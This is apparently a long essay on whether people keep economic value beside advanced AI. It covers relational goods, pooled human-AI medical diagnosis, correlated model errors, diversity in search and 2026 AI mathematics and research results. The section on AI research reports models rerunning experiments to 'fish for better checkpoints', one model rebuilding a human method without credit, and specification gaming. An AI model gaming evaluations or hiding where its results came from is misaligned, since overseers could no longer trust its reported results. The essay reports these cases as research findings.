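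Professional chess is thus a relational good. In a 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas described an experiment in which participants could spend real money on an art print. They offered much more for a unique print made by a person than for one made by an AI. Other participants, who were told that there were 500 copies, offered far less for the human print but the same for the AI print. Imas suggests that people pay for a connection with the artist, and that making 500 copies weakens it.

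According to Imas, relational goods could make people different from workhorses. A relational good loses value when a machine replaces the person providing it, even if nothing else about it changes. These goods are not limited to performances. Even if machines did most of a doctor's job, patients might still pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them.

### How much relational work could pay

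After AGI, companies could build more machines much faster than the human population could grow, so human services would remain scarce. Imas and Trammell discussed with Patel whether this scarcity would make human services a large part of the economy. The answer depends partly on how quickly people get enough of everything else. Suppose a household spends $900 a month on machine-made goods and $100 on human services. If machine-made goods become a hundred times cheaper and the household wants only ten times as many, it will spend $90 on them. If it still spends $100 on human services, they will make up more than half of its spending.

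Trammell thinks this could happen but expects the opposite. He imagines an economist in Mongolia centuries ago who predicts that people will soon have all the yogurt, yurts and horses they want, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. If the household in the example bought another $1,900 worth of new machine-made goods each month, the share going to people would fall to about 5 percent.

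A small share of total spending can still be a good income, as in Restrepo's wage model, unless people have to compete with machines for land or energy. If total spending grew a hundredfold while the share going to human services fell to a tenth of its earlier level, people would receive ten times as much as before.

Patel also objected that many of the richest people invest most of their wealth rather than spend it, and that after AGI, machines could do all the work those investments pay for. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more than others and could eventually own most of the wealth. Imas replied that rich people have usually accumulated money to win admiration, and have ended up buying things or building libraries. But that is partly because they die and leave their fortunes to heirs or foundations that spend them, which much longer lives could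 change. If AIs came to own wealth themselves, Imas sees no reason to expect them to prefer dealing with humans.

Human customers could also lose their preference for humans. Many people might come to regard an AI therapist as better than a human one. Imas replies that people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children, so natural selection should preserve the preference. But natural selection takes many generations, and tastes in therapists could change within one.

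Even heavy spending on relational goods may support few people. Suppose a million fans each spend $10 a year watching chess, and all of it goes to the players. Divided equally, the $10 million would cover the $15,000 subsistence cost of about 670 players. If the top 20 took 90 percent, the remaining $1 million would cover only about 67 others. Another good player would add little, because all the fans can watch the same game.

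Nursing, teaching and other in-person work could spread the money more widely, because a nurse can sit with only a few patients at a time. The art-print experiment offers some support for this idea, because buyers valued the human print less when many others could have a copy. Imas thinks performers are the wrong model for relational work, which he expects to be mostly the human part of ordinary jobs. But he acknowledges that economists have little data on how much more customers would pay to keep a person in those jobs, or how many jobs that would save.

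## Medical diagnosis by mixed groups of doctors and AI

An AI that is more accurate than any doctor could still make better diagnoses with a doctor's help, if they make different mistakes. This version of the diversity argument assumes the least about human ability, because people don't have to be better than machines at anything. Diagnosis is a good test of it, since researchers can give doctors and AI the same cases and count how many each gets right. Unlike chess engines, AI systems also still make many diagnostic errors that someone else could catch.

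### When a weaker judge helps

Error correlation measures how much two judges tend to err in the same direction on the same cases. It is 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together. Suppose an AI and a doctor each estimate the width of tumours from scans. Their errors each average zero over many patients, but the AI is typically off by 1 millimetre and the doctor by 3. The error variance, which is the average squared error, is therefore 1 for the AI and 9 for the doctor.

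A hospital can take a weighted average of the doctor's and the AI's estimates. If the AI is typically off by 1 millimetre, the doctor is typically off by 3, and their errors are uncorrelated, then giving the doctor a weight of w produces an error variance of (1 − w)² + 9w². This is lowest when w is 0.1, where it is 0.90, so a doctor who is three times as inaccurate as the AI still reduces the variance by 10 percent. The hospital has to know roughly how reliable each is, because equal weights would raise the variance to 2.5. If the doctor is typically off by 10 millimetres, the best weight is about 0.01 and the variance falls only to 0.99.

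More generally, if the AI's typical error is a, the human's is h and the correlation is r:

best weight on the human = (a² − r × a × h) ÷ (a² + h² − 2 × r × a × h)

The doctor's weight is positive only if r is less than a ÷ h, which is one third for the doctor who is off by 3 millimetres. At a correlation of 0.2, this doctor cuts the variance only to 0.98, and at one third the doctor adds nothing. Above one third the best weight is negative, which means moving the hospital's estimate slightly away from the doctor's. That could help only if the hospital knew the correlation accurately.

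As AI improves, a ÷ h falls, and people can help only if their errors are less correlated with the AI's. If the AI's typical error fell to 0.3 millimetres, the correlation would have to be below 0.1. Even a doctor with uncorrelated errors would then improve the AI by only 1 percent.

The hospital could also buy a second AI. If it is as accurate as the first and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging the two gives a variance of (1 + 0.6) ÷ 2, or 0.80. This reduction of 0.20 is twice what the doctor offered. Adding the doctor to the pair cuts the variance further, to about 0.73, so the doctor's contribution falls from 0.10 to about 0.07.

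Even an unlimited number of such AIs couldn't get the variance below 0.60, because averaging doesn't remove errors they all share. Adding the doctor could cut it to 0.56. This supports the diversity argument, since more copies of the same kind of machine would not replace the doctor. But adding one AI instead of the doctor, with a typical error of 1 and errors unrelated to the others', would cut the variance to 0.375.

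### Pooling diagnoses

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) pooled diagnoses from doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals submit cases for others to diagnose. Physicians had given 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, and the researchers asked five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

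A program converted every diagnosis to a standard medical code, so different names for the same disease counted as one answer. It gave a diagnosis one point for ranking first on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It then multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how accurate the doctor or model had been on other cases, and added up the results for each diagnosis. Suppose a model with a weight of 0.6 ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a doctor with a weight of 0.5 ranks the clot first. Pneumonia gets 0.6 points and the clot gets 0.3 + 0.5, or 0.8, so the clot ranks first on the pooled list.

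A single physician listed the right diagnosis in 51 percent of cases, and individual models did so in 46 to 66 percent. Groups of five physicians reached 78 percent. Mixed groups outperformed groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one physician improved every model, but helped the best model least. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

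Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and models making different errors. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to name the same disease than two models that were both wrong. Points for wrong answers were therefore spread over many diseases, while the right answer received points from both physicians and models.

However, the errors were not independent. The best model missed 34 percent of cases, and a single physician got about 30 percent of those right, so both missed about 24 percent of all cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 17 percent. The correlation was about 0.3. Some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a study of breast scans in which the tumours that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. It adds that models trained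 on medical writing may pick up the habits of thought that mislead doctors.

Much of the benefit of pooling diagnoses doesn't require a doctor. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) found that single models listed the right diagnosis in 59.0 percent of cases on average, while three models together did so in 75.3 percent.

Zöller and colleagues consider the gains they found an upper limit on what clinics could expect, partly because editors chose the cases for their educational value. But the doctors and the models read the same text, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and notice something that nobody wrote down. Until machines can examine patients too, this should make the doctor's errors less like the AI's.

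### When doctors can override the AI

In the pooled groups, each member answered without seeing the others' answers, and a fixed rule combined the answers. Usually, though, the AI makes a suggestion and a person decides whether to follow it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems it covered. On average, the combination did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect by convention.

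The average combines two kinds of experiment with opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and an AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73 percent, but people scored only 55 percent, and together they scored 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

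Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor in 80, with independent errors. Both are right in 72 cases and both are wrong in 2. In the other 26, the AI is right 18 times and the doctor 8 times. If the doctor decides which diagnosis to use, they have to choose correctly in more than 18 of those 26 cases to do better than the AI alone. A doctor who chose by tossing a coin would average 85 correct diagnoses, and one who always kept their own diagnosis would get 80.

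A rule that always sided with the AI would score 90, so a well-designed pool has little risk of doing worse than the AI alone. To score above 90, the rule needs more information, such as ranked lists, degrees of confidence or additional judges. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, for example, the system took the simple average of the AI's probability and a senior clinician's confidence. The combination was right 98.1 percent of the time on one set of scans, compared with 96.8 percent for the senior clinicians. The AI alone averaged 97 percent across several sets, so the clinicians may have added about a point, or nothing if the first set happened to be easy.

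Doctors sometimes trust an AI's advice too little and sometimes too much. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI was more accurate than most of them, but its advice did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had received 20 hours of training in using AI.

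The AI can also lose its independence. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75 percent with ordinary reference sources, 82 percent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 percent when it gave the first. The AI alone scored 87 percent, which was not significantly different from the teams' scores. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, according to Amoei and colleagues, it repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it answered second and 3 percent when it answered first.

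In August 2026 the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla published an essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They answered yes for the cognitive parts of medicine. According to Physicians Practice (2026), they argued that once AI outperforms doctors at a task, having a doctor review its work tends to make the results worse. The meta-analysis supports this for doctors who can overrule the AI, but it doesn't rule out that a doctor's opinion could help if it were combined with the AI's and given a small weight.

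The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that physicians have to be in the loop. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in the emergency room. If patients preferred human doctors, the doctors' care would be a relational good, valued partly because a person provides it, even if they caught none of the AI's mistakes.

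### How often models make the same mistakes

A second AI is a good substitute for a doctor only if its errors differ from the first one's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

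Several papers measure the correlation directly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures it for rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) for forecasts. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures it for recent models on exam questions, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) covers 62 varied tasks. The last column of the table applies each correlation to the tumour example, where one AI has an error variance of 1.

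| Task and models | Error correlation | Variance after averaging two AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates, different small models | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Numerical estimates, same model asked twice | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Forecasts, three leading companies' models | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Exam questions, 15 models | 0.38 to 0.46 | 0.69 to 0.73 |
| 62 tasks, most models | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 62 tasks, Claude and Gemini | 0.12 | 0.56 |

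The correlation of 0.6 in the earlier example is therefore realistic, but correlations vary widely. At 0.77 or above, a second AI helps about as much as, or less than, the doctor with a typical error of 3 millimetres. At 0.12, it helps more than four times as much. A buyer who can find two good models that fail on different questions needs a person much less.

People differ more from one another than most models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Adding three or four doctors to an AI would improve its estimates as much as adding a second AI whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's. This assumes that each doctor is typically off by 3 millimetres, and that the doctors' errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another and none with the AI's.

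Chen points out that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose there are four equally common types of question and three models, each of which fails on two types. If the models fail on types 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4 respectively, each pair fails together on a quarter of the questions, and all three fail on type 1. If they instead fail on types 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, each pair still fails together on a quarter of the questions, but at least one model is right on every question. A person who can answer type 1 questions is worth far more in the first case.

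Chen tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2 percent of the problems. This was more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A rule that chooses among the models' answers can't get those problems right, so a different kind of mind could add the most there, if it could solve them.

Someone also has to recognise the right answer when only some of the models give it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model scored 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right. A person who had not thought of the right answer could still add value by picking it from the models'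 answers, but this would depend on the person's judgement rather than on the variety they bring to the group.

### Results from newer models

The models that Zöller and colleagues used were already old by 2026. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025 they could no longer improve the newest models' answers, and those models outscored doctors working alone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. On a harder version in 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 and doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported.

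These scores show that a ÷ h is falling, so doctors' errors must be increasingly independent of the AI's for doctors to help. The scores don't measure how independent the errors are. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on both the ratio and the independence of errors in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*. They gave 150 invented cases, in Polish, to eight physicians and five AI systems, who all had to question a simulated patient. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina, one of the five systems.

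Doctorina's first choice was right in 82 percent of the 150 cases, compared with 57 percent for the physicians. The other four systems, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 67 and 79 percent. Doctorina missed 27 cases, and at least one of the other four systems got 19 of these right. All five systems missed the remaining eight, and the physicians got only one of those right.

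This is a much smaller contribution than in the 2025 study, where a single physician caught about 30 percent of the best model's misses. The two results aren't directly comparable. The earlier study tested one model at a time and accepted a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top five, while Nkansah and colleagues used five models together and accepted only the first choice. Each of their cases had only one or two physicians, and a larger group might have solved more of the eight. But a buyer can easily consult several models, so the comparison with several models is the one that matters to them.

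Companies have also begun to build variety into a single product. In October 2026, Microsoft presented a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts working through a case step by step. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026).

The evidence on human–AI teams has changed less. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their meta-analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read them. Human–AI teams again did better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall in the earlier meta-analysis was 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference isn't good evidence that the human contribution has shrunk. Teams did better when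 the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

### What a doctor's opinion costs

Everett and colleagues offered senior physicians $199 for a one-hour session, and each case took about 11 minutes. At that rate, a senior physician's opinion costs about $36. An AI's opinion is much cheaper. Chen collected more than 22,000 answers from 67 models for about $111, or at most half a cent each. Answers about long medical cases would cost more, but even at a hundred times that price, each would cost 50 cents.

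Nkansah and colleagues collected 240 answers from physicians, who found one diagnosis that all five AI systems had missed. At $36 per answer, that diagnosis would have cost $8,640. The four systems other than Doctorina gave about 600 answers and found 19 diagnoses that Doctorina had missed. At 50 cents each, those answers would cost $300, or about $16 per diagnosis. Both figures assume that somebody can tell which answer is right. A hospital should pay for physicians as well as AI systems if a missed diagnosis does $50,000 of harm, but only for AI systems if it does $1,000 of harm.

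If physicians charged only $10 an hour, the subsistence wage in the earlier example, an 11-minute opinion would cost about $1.83 and the extra diagnosis about $440. They would be worth hiring even for the $1,000 cases, although this wage would leave nothing to pay for years of medical training. A single diagnosis is also a very small sample, and if a sixth AI got it right, the physicians' value in this test would fall to zero.

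A hospital could spend less by consulting doctors only when its AIs disagree. It would then miss many errors, because AIs that are wrong often give the same wrong answer. To find those errors, doctors would have to diagnose a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, as Amoei and colleagues recommend before a hospital adopts any AI. They calculate that under one strict standard, a doctor and an AI whose errors are truly independent would pass even a 20,000-case audit only 60 percent of the time. At 11 minutes a case, that audit would take one doctor about two years. Hospitals would have to repeat the audit whenever the AI changed significantly. This would give some doctors steady work, but far less than diagnosing every patient does now.

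## Invention by AI: similar ideas and new mathematics

According to the diversity argument, people will keep their economic value longest in work like invention, which requires thinking of something new, unlike diagnosis, where a doctor and an AI choose among known diseases. This argument is based on the assumption that machines explore narrowly and return to the same few ideas however often they are asked. Language models do give very similar answers to many open-ended requests, but in 2026 they also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations.

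### Searchers stuck in different places

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, built the best-known model of why variety helps. In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver starts at one solution, looks at a few others, moves if one is better, and stops when none is. The stopping point is a local peak, which the solver's own method can't improve even if a much better solution exists elsewhere.

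Suppose eight pump designs are arranged in a circle, with values of 10, 40, 60, 30, 50, 20, 100 and 0. Ann looks one design ahead and then two ahead, and moves whenever she finds a better design. If she starts at a design worth 0, 10, 40 or 60, she stops at 60, because the next two designs are worth only 30 and 50. From the other four she reaches 100, so her average is 80. Ben looks two ahead and then one ahead, but he also gets stuck at 60 and averages 80. Clara looks only four designs ahead and averages 55.

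If Ann and Ben take turns, each continuing from where the other stopped, they still average 80. Ann and Clara average 100, because the best design is four places after the one where Ann gets stuck. They also do better than by working separately and keeping the better result. From the design worth 10, Ann alone reaches 60 and Clara alone 50, but by taking turns they reach 100. Page calls this superadditivity in *Making the Difference*, meaning that a combination of tools can achieve more than the same tools used separately.

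Hong and Page simulated this on a circle of 2,000 solutions with random values from 0 to 100. Each solver looked ahead by three different distances of up to 12 places, in a fixed order, which allows 1,320 solvers. Ten solvers picked at random reached about 94.5 on average, while the ten best reached about 92.6, because the best solvers used similar distances and got stuck at the same solutions. Random groups of 20 and 40 also beat groups of the best solvers, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*.

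Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random group of solvers almost certainly beats an equally large group of the best solvers. One assumption is that wherever one solver gets stuck, some other solver in the population can make an improvement. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called their arguments "fundamentally flawed". One problem is that the assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. If somebody can always improve a stuck solution, a group that includes every kind of solver can't stay stuck. And in a big enough population, the best solvers are all copies of one solver, so a group of them does no better than one alone.

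Defenders replied that in the simulations, groups chosen for how much their members differ do even better than random groups, so variety itself must be helping. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, by Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't provide reliable evidence of when it does. One difficulty is that the models assign values to solutions at random, so knowing the value of one solution doesn't help predict the values of similar ones, and expertise is no use. A real chemist who knows that one compound works can make a good guess about which related compounds to try.

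Hong and Page's solvers are all computer programs, which is a bigger difficulty for the diversity argument. A programmer could turn Ann into Clara by changing a couple of numbers. A computer could also find the best of the eight pump designs every time by testing them all, with no need for varied solvers. The model does support using varied searchers on problems too large to search completely, but it gives no reason to expect that they will be people.

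### How similar AI ideas are

Some of the first evidence of narrow exploration came from people using AI. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of the writers could see story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories by writers who could see up to five AI ideas about 8 percent more novel than stories written without AI. But stories by writers who could see one AI idea were about 11 percent more similar to one another than stories written without AI. Using AI could thus help a writer while leaving readers with less variety overall.

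Lennart Meincke and colleagues found the same tendency in brainstorming. They asked GPT-4 for new products that would cost students less than $50, and its ideas were less varied than those of groups of people. They later analyzed a task in which people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Everyone who worked without ChatGPT had a unique idea, but only 6 percent of the ideas from people who used it were unique. Nine ChatGPT users gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

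*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, examined models on their own. They gave each of 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times. They report that the 1,250 responses formed just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also measured similarity across many requests. Their software turned each response into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with related meanings. Two texts with identical lists score 1, and unrelated texts score near 0. In 79 percent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. The 50 most similar responses to a request typically came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had distinct ideas.

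Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test on 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, collecting 9,000 responses across twelve topics. For time, they found one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. Of the 750 responses about time, 81 percent mentioned a river, 18 percent a sculptor, 16 percent a pickpocket and 14 percent a weaver. These add up to more than 100 percent because some responses listed several metaphors. Of the 617 responses that settled on one, 85 percent used the river. Time was also the least varied of the twelve topics, measured by the average similarity of each model's responses.

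Schaeffer and colleagues also doubt that a similarity of 0.8 means two responses express the same idea. One metaphor might compare time to a river and another to a thief, but their similarity score is raised by the fact that both are short English sentences about time. Pairs of responses with clearly different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In the 2025 data, 61 percent of all pairs of responses to the same request scored above 0.8. The models therefore do converge, but less than one would infer from the raw scores.

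Neither paper measures how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, going back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a thousand people might choose it nearly as often as the models did. They tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that most came from language models and didn't use them as a baseline. The direct evidence that people are more varied than AI therefore comes mostly from the earlier brainstorming experiments, which used models that are now several generations old.

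### The price of variety from machines

The easiest way to get more varied answers is to reword the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that asked the model to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose another. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery worked best. By one measure of how many independent ways the responses differed, this raised the variety within each model from 17.4 to 28.9, and the variety across all the models together from 43.7 to 120.2.

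The number of ideas rose much less. Another AI sorted the responses by their main idea, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how many equally common ideas would give the same variety. The result rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet instruction, a change that could easily be due to chance. Among the responses that the AI could sort, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the AI failed to sort about twice as many responses with the instruction as without it, which makes both results less certain. Much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

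In Meincke and colleagues' product test, the most effective prompt asked GPT-4 to list short ideas, then make them bolder and more different from one another, and finally write them up. This closed most of the gap in variety between GPT-4's ideas and those of human groups, and required only a longer response. The test covered a single kind of product, and a group of students is not a very demanding comparison for an argument about eight billion people.

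Verbalized sampling, a method introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, asks a model for several answers at once, with an estimate of how probable each one is. The reasoning is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a range of jokes gives a typical range, which contains more of what it has learned. Zhang and colleagues reported 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as with an ordinary request. This figure compares the models with their own usual output, so it doesn't measure how close they came to the variety of a group of people. The method takes roughly as much extra computation as writing a few more answers.

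Evolutionary search can go further when a computer can score the results. The program changes existing solutions, tests the new ones and keeps some to change again. If it kept only the highest-scoring ones, its solutions would soon all resemble the current best. Programs such as MAP-Elites therefore sort solutions by their features and keep the best of each type. A search for pump designs might keep the best light pump, the best quiet one and the best plastic one, even if a heavy, noisy steel pump scored higher than all three. A weak design sometimes leads to a strong one after several more changes.

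Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) combines this kind of search with language models that suggest changes to computer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record. This shows that a varied archive can help machines beat the best human result on a problem, though it doesn't measure how varied their ideas are. The method needs far more computing than rewording a prompt, because the computer has to test every change. It also relies on people to decide which differences count, as did the ten chess players that Zahavy and colleagues trained in one network.

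Even without these methods, a buyer can ask more often. Only 7 of the 750 metaphors in the 2026 test, about 0.9 percent, compared time to a book. A buyer who wanted a 95 percent chance of getting that comparison at least once would need about 320 responses from the same mix of models. At half a cent each, the highest cost per answer in Chen's tests, those responses would cost $1.60. But someone would also have to read them all and recognize the good one. At a minute per response and $10 an hour, the reading would cost about $53, more than thirty times as much as producing the responses.

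The similarity of AI ideas matters most where judging an idea is expensive. If a computer can judge each one for a fraction of a cent, a buyer can sort through hundreds of similar ideas to find one that is different. But asking more times doesn't help if the models never produce the idea the buyer needs.

### Mathematical discoveries in 2026

AI has made some of its most surprising discoveries in mathematics, where computers can check answers. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points arranged as a unit square give four such pairs, but arranged as two unit-sided equilateral triangles that share a side, they give five. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, no arrangement could do much better than a suitably scaled grid. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside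 mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported.

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that turn several numbers into several new ones by adding and multiplying. One such rule replaces x and y with x and y + x², and subtracting x² reverses it. The conjecture was that a rule of this kind can always be reversed by another such rule if its Jacobian determinant, which describes how the rule stretches space around each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown this to be false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means no rule can recover both. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify, but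 that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

The discovery therefore can't be explained as a fast machine trying every possibility. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without finding the rule that the search found. On the diversity argument's own terms, a machine found an idea that varied human minds had missed.

The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread among the other numbers.

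Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that they had run several Lean checkers and found every step valid.

When Alpöge released the proof, nobody could explain in ordinary mathematical terms what was new in its approach. He had tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026). A person reading one line of the code per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish, and probably still wouldn't understand it. The way of working was certainly new, in that mathematicians could establish the result before anyone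 understood the whole argument.

People still contributed a great deal. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he found the proof "working with Claude", which credits both without dividing the work between them. People also developed the number theory the proof builds on, wrote Lean and its checkers, and ran the checks. Yates adds that a checker confirms only that the steps follow from the definitions, so experts also have to compare the formal statement with the original hypothesis. But nearly all of this work required expert knowledge, and much of it, such as inventing Lean, won't have to be repeated for the next proof.

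On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September, so a second search by different people using a different company's tools found something the first had not. This fits Hong and Page's model well, though it doesn't show whether the useful difference came from the people or the machines.

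These results show that machines can find important mathematical ideas that people have missed. They are still compatible with a model exploring only a narrow range of approaches. Suppose a model tries the right kind of approach once in 10,000 attempts. After 30,000 attempts, it has a 95 percent chance of having tried it. If each attempt costs $10 and a computer checks it for free, the search costs $300,000, which is cheap for a famous theorem. If an expert had to spend an hour checking each attempt, the checking would take 15 people a year. Automatic checking makes up for the lack of variety, but most fields have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean.

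### Research without an answer key

Research in machine learning is a harder test, because an experiment can take days and a higher score may be due to chance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a 2026 test in which Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The target was the improvement from self-distillation policy optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published the method too recently for either model to have seen it.

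Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of training time, the figure was 15 percent, and the gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model).

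Part of the difficulty was carrying out an idea rather than thinking of one. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in their training data but couldn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of that method without giving credit. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In this test, people's advantage came partly from skill at doing experiments rather than from having unusual ideas.

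The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* gives an example of AIs getting stuck. The task was to train a program, as quickly as possible, to recognise small pictures. The starting program went through its training pictures 10.5 times. In every run, two models settled on cutting this to between 9 and 9.75 times, which produced most of their improvement of about 23 percent. Both also considered training on smaller pictures at first, but neither tried it. Fable later set a record with that idea.

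The two models behaved much like Ann and Ben, who stop at the same design because their methods overlap. But the models had already considered the idea, so they needed better judgement about what to try more than they needed a new idea. Fable, which got further, is also an AI model, so an owner who could afford to run it as well would not have needed a person to get further.

Agents show the same reluctance to change direction on longer projects. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. When their own reviews found weaknesses, they added caveats to their findings and went on with unpromising work. Both stopped with more than half of their experiment budget unspent, though they could see how much was left. Prime Intellect, which has run research contests for AI agents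 lasting up to eight days, also found in its earlier experiments that agents struggled to come up with new ideas. It suggests they may have focused too much on improvements other people had already submitted.

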